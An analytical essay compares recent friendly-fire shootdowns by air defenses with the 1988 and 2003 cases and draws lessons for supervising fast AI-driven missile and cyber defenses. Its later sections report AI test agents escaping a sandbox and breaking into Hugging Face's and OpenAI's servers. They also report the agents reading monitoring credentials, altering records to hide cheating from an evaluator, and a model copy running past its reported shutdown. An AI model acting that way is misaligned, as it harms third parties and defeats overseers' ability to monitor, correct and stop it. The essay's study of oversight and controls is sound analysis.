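Since 2020, air defenses have mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. People decided to fire in the first two cases and may have done so in the third, so the cases help test how much automation contributed to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The important facts in each case are what the system showed, who decided, how long they had, and which link or check failed.

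### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected a counterattack, so it put its air defenses on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units close to Tehran's international airport. Four hours later one of those units, which belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, fired two missiles at Flight 752 as it climbed away from the airport. All 176 people aboard died.

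The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four. Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. Because 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens, the Government of Canada also investigated, and it published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) three months later. The Iranian investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their inquiry. The Canadian team had no access to the crash site, the witnesses or the Tor's recorders, and it relied partly on classified material that outsiders cannot check. But the Canadians found no reason to doubt the times in Iran's reports, and security cameras recorded two launches about 30 seconds apart, as Iran had said.

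Iran's final report attributes the mistake first to a radar that the crew had left misaligned by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report gave the figure as 107 degrees and said the error "initiated a hazard chain," according to the German broadcaster DW. This misalignment rotates the whole radar picture around the vehicle. An aircraft to the southeast, at a compass bearing of 135 degrees, appears at 240 degrees (135 + 105), to the southwest, toward Iraq. If the operator had orders to watch a sector of sky facing Iraq, the rotated picture would have shown airport departures in that sector.

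The rotation does not change a track's distance, speed or height. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the rotation should not have made a climbing airliner look like an incoming cruise missile, although nobody outside Iran knows how precisely this vehicle displayed height. The operator was shown a wrong direction, much as the Patriot crews were shown a wrong label. He may also have had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing and failed to use it, like the officers around Captain Rogers in 1988.

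The operator, not the Tor's computer, decided to fire. According to Iran, he began analyzing the track at 06:13:56 and categorized it as a threat. Twenty-three seconds later he tried to report it to the coordination center that had to approve any launch, but the message never arrived. He fired 20 seconds after that, 43 seconds after he began the analysis. Three days after the shootdown, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told reporters that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but the logged times are better evidence.

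The operator had two more chances to stop the attack. The first missile took about 17 seconds to reach the aircraft. Because the Tor steers its missiles by radio commands from the vehicle, he could probably have prevented the hit by cutting off the guidance. He fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first, apparently because he saw that the target was still flying. The Canadian team had information that he may have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, the accident suggests that better-qualified operators would not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

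Iran maintains that the operator broke the rules by firing without approval, and the Canadian team found nothing to contradict this. If so, only the rules required approval, because the vehicle let him launch without it. The rules implied that an operator who got no answer should hold fire, but one who expects a cruise missile to hit may take the silence as a reason to fire.

The silence remains unexplained. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack and thought an overloaded network was more likely, but it could not confirm that the operator had called. A network failure should have affected other missile units too, but Iran has not indicated that it did.

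Others in the Iranian military had the information the Tor crew needed. Iran's one precaution for flights leaving Tehran was to require military clearance before each aircraft started its engines. Flight 752 received that clearance at 05:55, almost 20 minutes before the launch, and the military's coordination center also received the civil radar data. No public evidence shows that any of this information reached the crew. The airliner's transponder was working, but the IFF equipment on Russian systems may use a different radio band from the one civil transponders answer. The Canadian team could not establish whether this vehicle had IFF equipment or whether it was switched on.

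Iran and Canada disagree most about what happened before Flight 752 took off. Iran claims that the crew caused the misalignment by moving the vehicle 100 meters at 04:54, then left it on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have sat inactive for more than an hour. Four airliners took off on similar paths during that time. If the radar was on, each should have appeared to come from Iraq, and the unit's headquarters should have noticed that the directions were wrong. The Canadians concluded that headquarters very likely missed many opportunities to correct the error.

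That conclusion is reasonable if the radar was on, but it makes the operator's decision harder to explain, because he would have watched four similar tracks pass harmlessly before he fired at the fifth. In Iran's version, Flight 752 was probably the first departure he saw with the misaligned radar. Hajizadeh offered a partial explanation that fits either version, saying that the air-defense network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night.

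The simplest protection would have been to keep airliners on the ground. Iran had more reason than most countries to know this, because the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 had led to international guidance on military activity near civil aircraft. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* quotes Iran's risk assessment, in which the military recognized that its own defenses might mistake an airliner for an enemy and planned to stop all commercial flights once an air attack began. The plan did not cover the hours of waiting for an attack, when crews were most likely to mistakenly believe one had begun. British Airways learned of Iran's missile launch at 03:25 and began to keep its aircraft out of Iraqi and Iranian airspace. Iran had hours in which it could have made the same decision for every airline.

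### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the Harry S. Truman, an aircraft carrier in the same strike group. Both aviators ejected before the missile hit and survived. The strike group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships. Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting group, so the age of the system does not explain the error.

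The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The crew had mistaken two F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online. They fired at both jets, hitting one and nearly hitting the other. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The pilot saw the interceptor rise as he descended toward the carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). A jet landing on a carrier flies toward the ships, as an anti-ship missile does, which may have made the mistake more likely. The Tornado crew had a similar problem in 2003 as they descended toward their base. But returning jets were routine for Gettysburg, because the cruiser's job was to protect the carrier.

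Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps in the minutes before the shootdown. Anyone who suspects friendly fire can call the Navy code word "Bittersweet" over the radio, but by the time commanders recognized what was happening, it was too late to use it. A spoken warning works only if someone notices the error, finds a free circuit and is heard before the missile arrives. If a crew believes a missile is approaching at 300 meters a second from 30 kilometers away, the whole exchange has to fit into 100 seconds.

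Marine Corps Times also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a summary reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy blamed a lack of integrated training with the other units in the group. The Navy's TADMUS research after 1988 addressed a different weakness. It dealt mostly with displays and with teams in a single control room, but Gettysburg's crew also had to keep track of what the carrier and its aircraft were doing.

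The case also weakens the Georgetown study's comparison, which favored the Navy's reliance on human judgment over the Army's trust in automation, because Gettysburg's team fired at two friendly jets. But one failure in a long campaign does not show that the Navy's approach is worse. News accounts attribute the mistake to the crew, their preparation and their equipment, and do not describe it as blind trust in a computer.

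The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials repeatedly called this accident and three others on the same deployment preventable. The claim has some support because the Navy could have arranged more joint training before the ships sailed, although almost any accident is preventable in hindsight.

### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

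Friendly fire again brought down American aircraft during the 2026 war with Iran. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on March 1 (7:03 a.m. on March 2 in Kuwait), and all six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during a battle that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

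Central Command did not identify the weapon, and many people assumed that a ground battery had fired. According to the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, The Wall Street Journal's sources suggested that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot may have shot down all three F-15s. This is compatible with Central Command's account, because fighters are part of a country's air defenses. Video of one falling jet, with its tail fins destroyed and its engines on fire, fits a small missile fired from behind, but it is weaker evidence than a statement from either government would be.

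If a pilot did fire, the engagement was not automatic. It was daylight, and a pilot close enough to use a short-range missile might have been able to recognize an F-15 by eye. Nobody has publicly explained what he saw or how long he had to decide. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in the country.

Investigators were checking whether the jets' IFF worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew their planned routes, and whether the two sides could talk to each other. Broken transponders are unlikely to explain three losses at once. If one friendly transponder in 20 fails, and the failures are independent, the chance that the transponders on three particular aircraft all fail is 1 in 8,000. A shared cause is far more plausible, such as outdated codes, a fault in the shooter's equipment, radio interference or a failure to send an IFF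 query.

Blame between the allies was settled quickly, but the cause was not. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service figures in September still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The figures confirm who was responsible for the losses but do not explain how they happened.

### Six cases side by side

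The table sets these three cases beside the ones from 1988 and 2003.

| Case | What the shooter believed, and why | Who decided to fire | Time to decide | Link or check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | A diving F-14, because crew members misreported correct data | The ship's captain | 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent | Nobody compared the spoken report with a console |
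| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, because the computer labeled it as one | The battery's crew | About a minute | The jet's IFF, and the battery's link to its headquarters |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile, because several batteries displayed one | The battalion command post, or automatic mode after it readied the launchers | Seconds | The standby check, and confirmation from radars that may have shared an error |
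| Flight 752, 2020 | A cruise missile from Iraq, because the radar was misaligned | The Tor operator | 43 seconds | Radar alignment, and the call to the coordination center |
| Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | An anti-ship missile, after a series of missteps | The cruiser's crew | Minutes for the whole episode | Joint training, equipment, and a warning that came too late |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | A threat of some kind, for reasons not made public | Possibly one Kuwaiti pilot | Not made public | Under investigation: IFF, flight routes and communications |

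Automatic firing is a likely cause of only one of the six cases, the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18, and only if Hawley's account is right. A computer's wrong label was central to both Patriot cases, but people also misidentified aircraft with a correct radar track in 1988 and with a badly aligned radar in 2020. Removing automatic mode would therefore not end these mistakes, although it might have saved Lieutenant White.

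In every case, the defenders feared an attack. The Vincennes was fighting gunboats, Iran was expecting an American counterattack, and Kuwait had just been hit. Fear makes people think they have less time. The Iranian Tor operator gave his headquarters 20 seconds to answer, although he would have seen that the airliner was harmless if he had waited.

Friendly or civil aircraft were also flying nearby, usually on routine flights. Two were scheduled airliners that had just taken off, and three were military jets returning to a base or a carrier. In all five cases, someone on the ground or on another ship knew who the aircraft was, or could have worked it out. The shooter did not know, and more time alone would not have changed that. This is the most useful common feature, because commanders can pass on flight plans and keep routes away from batteries well before anyone has to decide whether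 to fire.

Communication links failed in at least three of the six shootdowns. The Tor crew and the battery that shot down the Tornado could not reach the people who might have stopped them, and the admiral overseeing Vincennes had lost his data link. White, however, was killed even though the links between the batteries were working.

Identification failed in all six cases because a mistaken shootdown, by definition, involves misidentifying the aircraft. It failed in different ways, which call for different remedies. A better transponder would have helped the Tornado but not Flight 655, whose civil code the Vincennes had received.

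Militaries have learned unevenly from earlier shootdowns. Iran lost an airliner to a nervous US crew in 1988, but in 2020 it left its own airspace open to civilian flights while its air defense crews were on edge. The US Navy had studied teamwork in control rooms for years before it sent out a strike group whose ships had trained too little together.

### The shots that nobody hears about

All six cases are failures, and governments released the information they did because aircraft were lost. They rarely describe successful engagements in comparable detail, and they publish even less about times when a crew nearly fired but stopped. The list of failures is also incomplete. For example, it omits an African Express aircraft lost in May 2020, which Iran's investigators listed.

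Most of the few publicly known halted engagements, including Gettysburg's targeting of a third aircraft, were disclosed because someone was already investigating a shootdown. If the Gettysburg case is typical, a warship could target a friendly jet and hold its fire without the public learning of it. The published record would then understate how often crews misidentify aircraft and how often they catch the mistake.

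The same information is missing for Flight 752. Nine other airliners left Tehran before it that morning, eight of them after Iran had attacked the bases in Iraq, and the Guards shot down none of them. The operator may have asked his headquarters about some of those flights and been told not to fire, which would be evidence that human supervision worked until the link failed. But his radar may have been off, in which case he never saw the flights and their safe departure is not evidence for supervision. Iran has released nothing that would show which happened.

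Without the missing cases, nobody can tell how dangerous a shared feature is. Let s be the share of mistaken shots in which a link was broken, and b the share of all time on alert in which links are broken. The risk with a broken link, compared with the risk when the link works, is

risk ratio = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

The six cases loosely suggest that s is one half. With that value, if links are down half the time, the ratio is 1 and broken links make no difference. If they are down 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 19, and repairing them should come before almost anything else. The accident reports give a rough value for s, but b would have to come from the uneventful nights, which armed forces have little reason to document for outsiders.

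The presence of fear in all six accidents likewise does not prove that fear causes mistakes, because crews who correctly shoot down real missiles are presumably frightened too. The six failures also do not show that people supervise air defenses badly in general, because crews could have made dozens or thousands of sound decisions under the same conditions.

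## What the two cases imply for people supervising fast AI defenses

Armed forces are buying software that recommends when to fire at aircraft and missiles, and that may later do the firing itself. Companies use AI to find intruders in their computer networks, and some security tools can disconnect a suspect computer without human approval. People supervise both kinds of defense, and in both an attack can move faster than a person can think it through.

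### AI aids for missile battles

The largest military project is Golden Dome, a shield that the United States plans to build against missiles aimed at its territory. The program's director, General Michael A. Guetlein, told a Senate subcommittee that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein, 2026). He warned that missiles are becoming faster, more maneuverable and more numerous, and that some carry decoys. In September 2026 he said that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move toward more automation as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who report this remark in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program but expect a large attack to leave no time for a person to decide on each shot.

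Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, may consist largely of existing defenses with some additions, including Patriot batteries.

The Army also wants AI in its Integrated Battle Command System, which connects radars and launchers. Major General Frank Lozano told Defense News (2025) that this would reduce the number of soldiers needed. His office planned to list what each operator does and which data lead to each decision, then write software to make those decisions. At certain "trigger points" the software would have to return the decision to a person. An industry executive quoted in Defense One (2025) imagined a crew of a dozen shrinking to "two men in a can." After 2003 the Army had tried the opposite, moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger center.

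The Air Force has tested AI advice in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone, according to Henley (2025), writing for an Air Force wing that took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that in the third, the best of several AI tools worked faster and made fewer errors than military professionals. According to Air Force figures in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, people typically took about 19 minutes to choose a course of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable, compared with 97 percent for the best AI tools.

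The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because it sets the best tools against typical people in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. It also tests a different skill from the one the Patriot crews lacked. The DASH tools proposed responses to a threat, while the crews needed to know whether the missile on their screen was real.

DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes the project's first large tests, which checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons. Such tests can show that a track reaches the right launcher, but not that a crew would notice a false track.

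### Attacks at machine speed

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time," the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to another machine. In criminal attacks in 2025, breakout time averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion. A defense has to cope with the fastest attacks as well as the average ones, though CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in alarming figures.

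AI agents carried out an unusually well-documented attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, might hold answers to the test, and broke into its servers between July 11 and 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of those servers and broke into OpenAI's own systems at the same time.

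Hugging Face's technical timeline (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the agents could quickly replace a failed attempt. They gained administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On the busiest day, Saturday, July 11, they took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). An analyst who spent 15 seconds on each of that day's actions would have needed 32 hours.

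People still had days to act. Hugging Face's security tools had produced several signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. The agents' last recorded action came on July 13, after the security team cut their network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted screening with finding the attack. The company then used AI to analyze the attackers' log in hours instead of days, and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, even on a weekend.

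OpenAI had more time. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the test environment. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, they found that someone had taken administrator control of a software server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 17, still unaware of its agents' part, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It made the connection three days later, when it reported some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

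### From Patriot to AI, premise by premise

Someone who reasons from the Patriot shootdowns to these newer defenses might argue as follows:

1. An attack moves faster than a person can deliberate.
2. The supervisor knows only what the system displays.
3. Real attacks are rare among harmless events, so many alarms are false.
4. Therefore a supervisor who has no time, no other source and many false alarms adds little.

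Lieutenant White's death fits this argument closely. The downing of Flight 655 fits it only in the pressure of time, because a console beside Captain Rogers showed the correct altitude. The Vincennes case instead raises the worry that people will add errors to a system whose data are right. Taken alone, the Patriot case would lead a designer to add human checks, and the Vincennes case to remove people from the path between the sensor and the decision.

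The claim about speed depends on when in a missile's flight the defense has to hit it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a commander some time to consult others. But its engines burn for only about three to five minutes, and an orbiting interceptor meant to hit it while they burn must launch within a fraction of that time. The US Space Force expects to demonstrate such interceptors in 2028, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. A person can hardly weigh each shot by these interceptors, or by Patriot against its short-range targets.

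In cyber defense, people are too slow to stop the fastest intruders but have time to respond to many others. A responder who gets a message after five minutes has missed a 27-second breakout but has 24 minutes left in an average one. At OpenAI in June, staff looked at the activity and correctly identified its source but judged it less serious than it was, a mistake that faster thinking would not have prevented.

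Golden Dome could give supervisors much better evidence than the Patriot crews had. Lieutenant General John Rafferty told Defense Daily that the Army could now combine sensors, launchers and command posts from across the country. A satellite that detects the heat of a rocket launch doesn't make the same errors as a ground radar. But software that blends every source into one track can hide disagreement among them. A commander might see a single high-confidence missile track when one radar has detected a launch and the satellite has detected nothing. The display would have to show the disagreement for the extra sensors to help her.

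Unlike an ordinary aircraft returning to base, a cyber intruder can hide evidence. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets involved, because the agents had encoded their traffic. But many organizations keep separate records of the same attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing lists of credentials. A neighboring radar's picture might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado in a similar way.

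In peacetime, real attacks would be so rare that nearly every alarm from a national missile shield would be false. In a massed attack, most alarms would be real, and the more common mistake would be to waste an interceptor on a decoy. The most dangerous time is the start of a crisis, when commanders expect an attack that has not begun, as Iranian commanders did on the night Iran shot down Flight 752. Guetlein's plan to automate more as the threat accelerates could loosen human control at that time. It would be safer to automate more only when there is evidence of launches, not just rising tension.

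Cyber defenders face real attackers far more often than air defense crews do, but they also look for a few serious events among many harmless ones. Hugging Face uses AI partly to separate real signals from what it calls the daily noise. A false alarm may do little damage in cyber defense, which makes the rarity of serious events less of a problem.

A nominal supervisor adds little against a short-range missile when she has no separate sensor, or against a network intruder who spreads within seconds. This argument does not apply to peacetime, to slower intrusions, or to the choices people make before an attack about what a system may do on its own.

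### Where the analogy weakens

A defense that isolates a computer can usually reconnect it, whereas a crew can take back a launch only during the seconds of the interceptor's flight. The firing rule set out earlier, under which acting is worthwhile when p > M ÷ (L + M), therefore sets very different thresholds for the two. Suppose that cutting off an office laptop for an hour costs $100 in lost work (M) and that letting an intruder spread costs $100,000 (L). Isolation is worthwhile even if the chance of a real intrusion is one in a thousand. For a hospital server, where a false alarm might cost $50,000, the threshold rises to one in three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why automatic isolation can be sensible for most computers and reckless for a few.

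Security software could also endanger a missile defense if it wrongly cut a battery's computers off from their network, leaving the crew as isolated as the one that fired on the Tornado. Golden Dome's planners appear to be starting cautiously, with what Defense Daily describes as "passive anomaly detection" by the end of 2026, which alerts people but leaves the response to them.

A faulty AI defense could make the same mistake everywhere at once. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. If an AI defense took a wrong action on millions of computers, undoing it may likewise take days, even if it is easy to undo on each one.

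Patriot's errors spread slowly enough that Echo Battery's crew reportedly learned overnight to distrust their screen. If every site failed in the same second, no crew would have time to learn that. Releasing an update to a few sites first would help, but it would also delay needed corrections at the others. In 1991, the corrected software reached Dhahran a day after the soldiers there were killed.

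An AI system may also give a persuasive but wrong explanation of what it has detected. Patriot showed its crews a symbol and some figures. A system built on a language model could add a fluent account of the launch point, speed and likely target, all based on one false track. The experiments described earlier found that explanations sometimes reduce complacency and sometimes encourage it, so this danger is plausible in a fire-control room but has not been measured there. The most useful explanation would name the sensor behind each claim, so that a person could see whether the claims all relied on the same one.

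The supervised AI might be untrustworthy, a problem with no parallel in 1988 or 2003. Patriot's computer was wrong, but its errors did not adapt to escape the crew's checks. OpenAI's review of the models behind the July attack found that they had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from an evaluator. Axios reported that during the incident, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors of its security monitoring tool. The agents might therefore have been able to tamper with sensors that a supervisor using the tool relied on.

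Those models were not defending anything, and OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that, in the same kind of evaluation, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce how often a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the result is a reason not to treat the July agents as typical. The models had also described their deceptions openly in their written reasoning. If an AI defense keeps an honest record of this kind, its supervisor can see more of how it reached a decision than a Patriot crew could.

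### Six design choices tested on the old failures

The table gives a judgment, based on the inquiries, of whether each of six measures would have prevented the shootdowns.

| Measure | Flight 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | White's F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance on area, time and target | Perhaps, if they had kept the ship from fighting under an airline route | Yes, if they had excluded anti-radiation missiles | No, because the track looked like a permitted target |
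| A check that uses separate sensors | No, because the radar was right | Probably, if the battery had been able to receive it | Probably |
| Reversible first steps | No, because the ship had already tried warnings | Perhaps, by shutting down the radar | Perhaps, if readying the launchers had not also fired them |
| Unbriefed surprises in tests | Perhaps | Only if the Army had acted on the results | Perhaps, by exposing the confusion over modes |
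| Longer crew training | Perhaps | Doubtful without contrary evidence | Probably, if it had included false tracks |
| Full automation within narrow bounds | Yes, if the bounds had excluded climbing aircraft and the captain could not fire outside them | Yes, if only ballistic missiles had qualified and crews could not fire at others | No |

Limits set in advance work against mistakes that someone can foresee. An order not to fire at anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado only if it had applied to the crew as well as the computer. In cyber defense, it is useful to limit how many computers software may isolate without approval. If the limit is 20 an hour, a fault can't shut down a whole company in a minute. But if an intruder spread to hundreds of machines, the software would need to isolate more than that, so a person would have to be ready to raise the limit.

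A check by separate sensors addresses the cause of the false track in White's case. Interference between radars doesn't produce the heat of a rocket launch, so a satellite that detected no launch would have provided strong evidence that there was no missile. The satellite report would still have had to reach the battalion within seconds. On Vincennes, a second sensor would have agreed with the first, and Rogers would still have heard the crew's mistaken reports. The ship needed a way to compare what people reported with what the instruments measured. Speech-recognition software could now monitor a command circuit and flag the word "descending" when the track is climbing, although it would sometimes misidentify words, and a captain would have to learn how often.

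Reversible first steps suit cyber defense better than air defense, where fewer are available. A cyber defender can make a user log in again, replace a credential or isolate one machine while someone investigates. A missile battery can shut down its radar, but then it can't see incoming ballistic missiles. Commanders must also be certain that a step is reversible, because readying the launchers in White's case was not.

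Tests that surprised crews with errors they had not been briefed on would have shown how they behaved when the screen was wrong. But Patriot's tests had already shown before the war that the system misclassified tracks, and that finding did not reach the crews. Hawley blames a development process he calls an "irreversible waterfall," in which formal tests come when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to change it. He would test prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change.

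For computer networks, OpenAI recommends that defenders continuously use their own AI agents to attack their systems. OpenAI's own experience shows the risk of doing so, because the July attack began as a test. Whoever runs such tests has to be able to stop them.

Longer crew training helps most when it includes cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley wants crews to practice on hard cases so they learn when to trust a system and when to look again. He points to nuclear submarines, air traffic control centers and aircraft carrier decks as organizations that stay reliable in unpredictable conditions because their people remain wary. In 2017 he thought that Patriot units did not meet that standard, and he admitted that constant wariness is hard to sustain. Training would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less than the one that shot down White, because its communications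 links gave it almost no way to check a doubt.

Cyber defenders have to practice with their tools as well. When Hugging Face began its investigation, the commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and advises others to have one ready in advance.

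Full automation within narrow bounds means that a system fires or isolates by itself, but only in conditions that people have specified. It could have spared Flight 655, which was climbing, if the system had been allowed to fire only on aircraft descending toward the ship. It would not have saved White, because the false track met any reasonable definition of a ballistic missile aimed at troops. Narrow bounds limit the kinds of mistake a system can make, but it still needs a correct track.

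Congress once set a limit of this sort. A law from the late 1980s that Hawley quotes barred defenses against missiles during or just after their powered ascent from firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would fall under that rule if it still applies. But one decision might cover an entire battle, as it did with Safeguard, so a commander could satisfy the rule without considering any individual target.

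### The case for less human involvement

Hawley warns about Patriot's automatic mode, but he accepts that a crew can't consider each missile in a massed attack. He describes operators as "too closely on-the-loop" when they distrust the automation and don't let it act as freely as such an attack requires. This is the opposite of the mistake made in 2003, and it could kill many more people. Crews that have heard a lot about friendly fire may be more likely to make this mistake.

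*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School study, simulated a defense that became more automated as pressure increased. When the threat left enough time, people made the decisions. AI assisted them under moderate pressure, and the system decided alone under the heaviest pressure. The team left the simulation of several simultaneous engagements for later work, although full automation matters most in those cases.

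Officials and contractors go further. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación. In SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton calls the human "the weak point in the loop" and thinks some situations may require a "full auto mode."

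The Vincennes shootdown gives Biltgen some support, because people introduced the error there. The Patriot shootdowns give him less, because the crews mostly went along with the computer. Without the crews, the system would have shot down the same aircraft a few seconds sooner.

The case for letting software act without prior approval is strongest when the action is easy to reverse and useless if late. When an intruder can move to a second computer in 27 seconds, software should isolate the first one at once and let a person decide afterward whether to reconnect it. Waiting for approval protects only the owners of the few machines that would be dangerous to disconnect.

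### The case for more human involvement

Human involvement helps most when a false alarm would be catastrophic and there is time to check. In peacetime, a national shield that mistook another country's space launch for an attack could destroy a rocket and start a crisis. A commander with a few minutes, a telephone and a list of scheduled launches could prevent that. The Patriot crews had no equivalent list, but returning aircraft had flight plans, and a person with access to them could have saved the Tornado.

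An AI that may be untrustworthy strengthens the case, because its supervisors need a way to stop it that the AI does not control. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, on the assumption that a capable model may attack the controls. Shutting an AI down can also take longer than supervisors expect. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but six days later it found another copy still in use.

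Adding people alone would not be enough. The Vincennes had a full control room, and OpenAI had staff on call. Both needed a different source of evidence and the habit of acting on it.

Lozano's trigger points, at which software would return a decision to a person, are meant to give supervisors a role between approving everything and approving nothing. Their usefulness depends largely on what sets them off. Software that returned only the tracks it was unsure about would not have returned White's, because that track looked more convincing than any false one the crew had seen. A trigger based on facts outside the track, such as friendly aircraft nearby or no launch detected by any other kind of sensor, would have been more likely to return the decision to a person.
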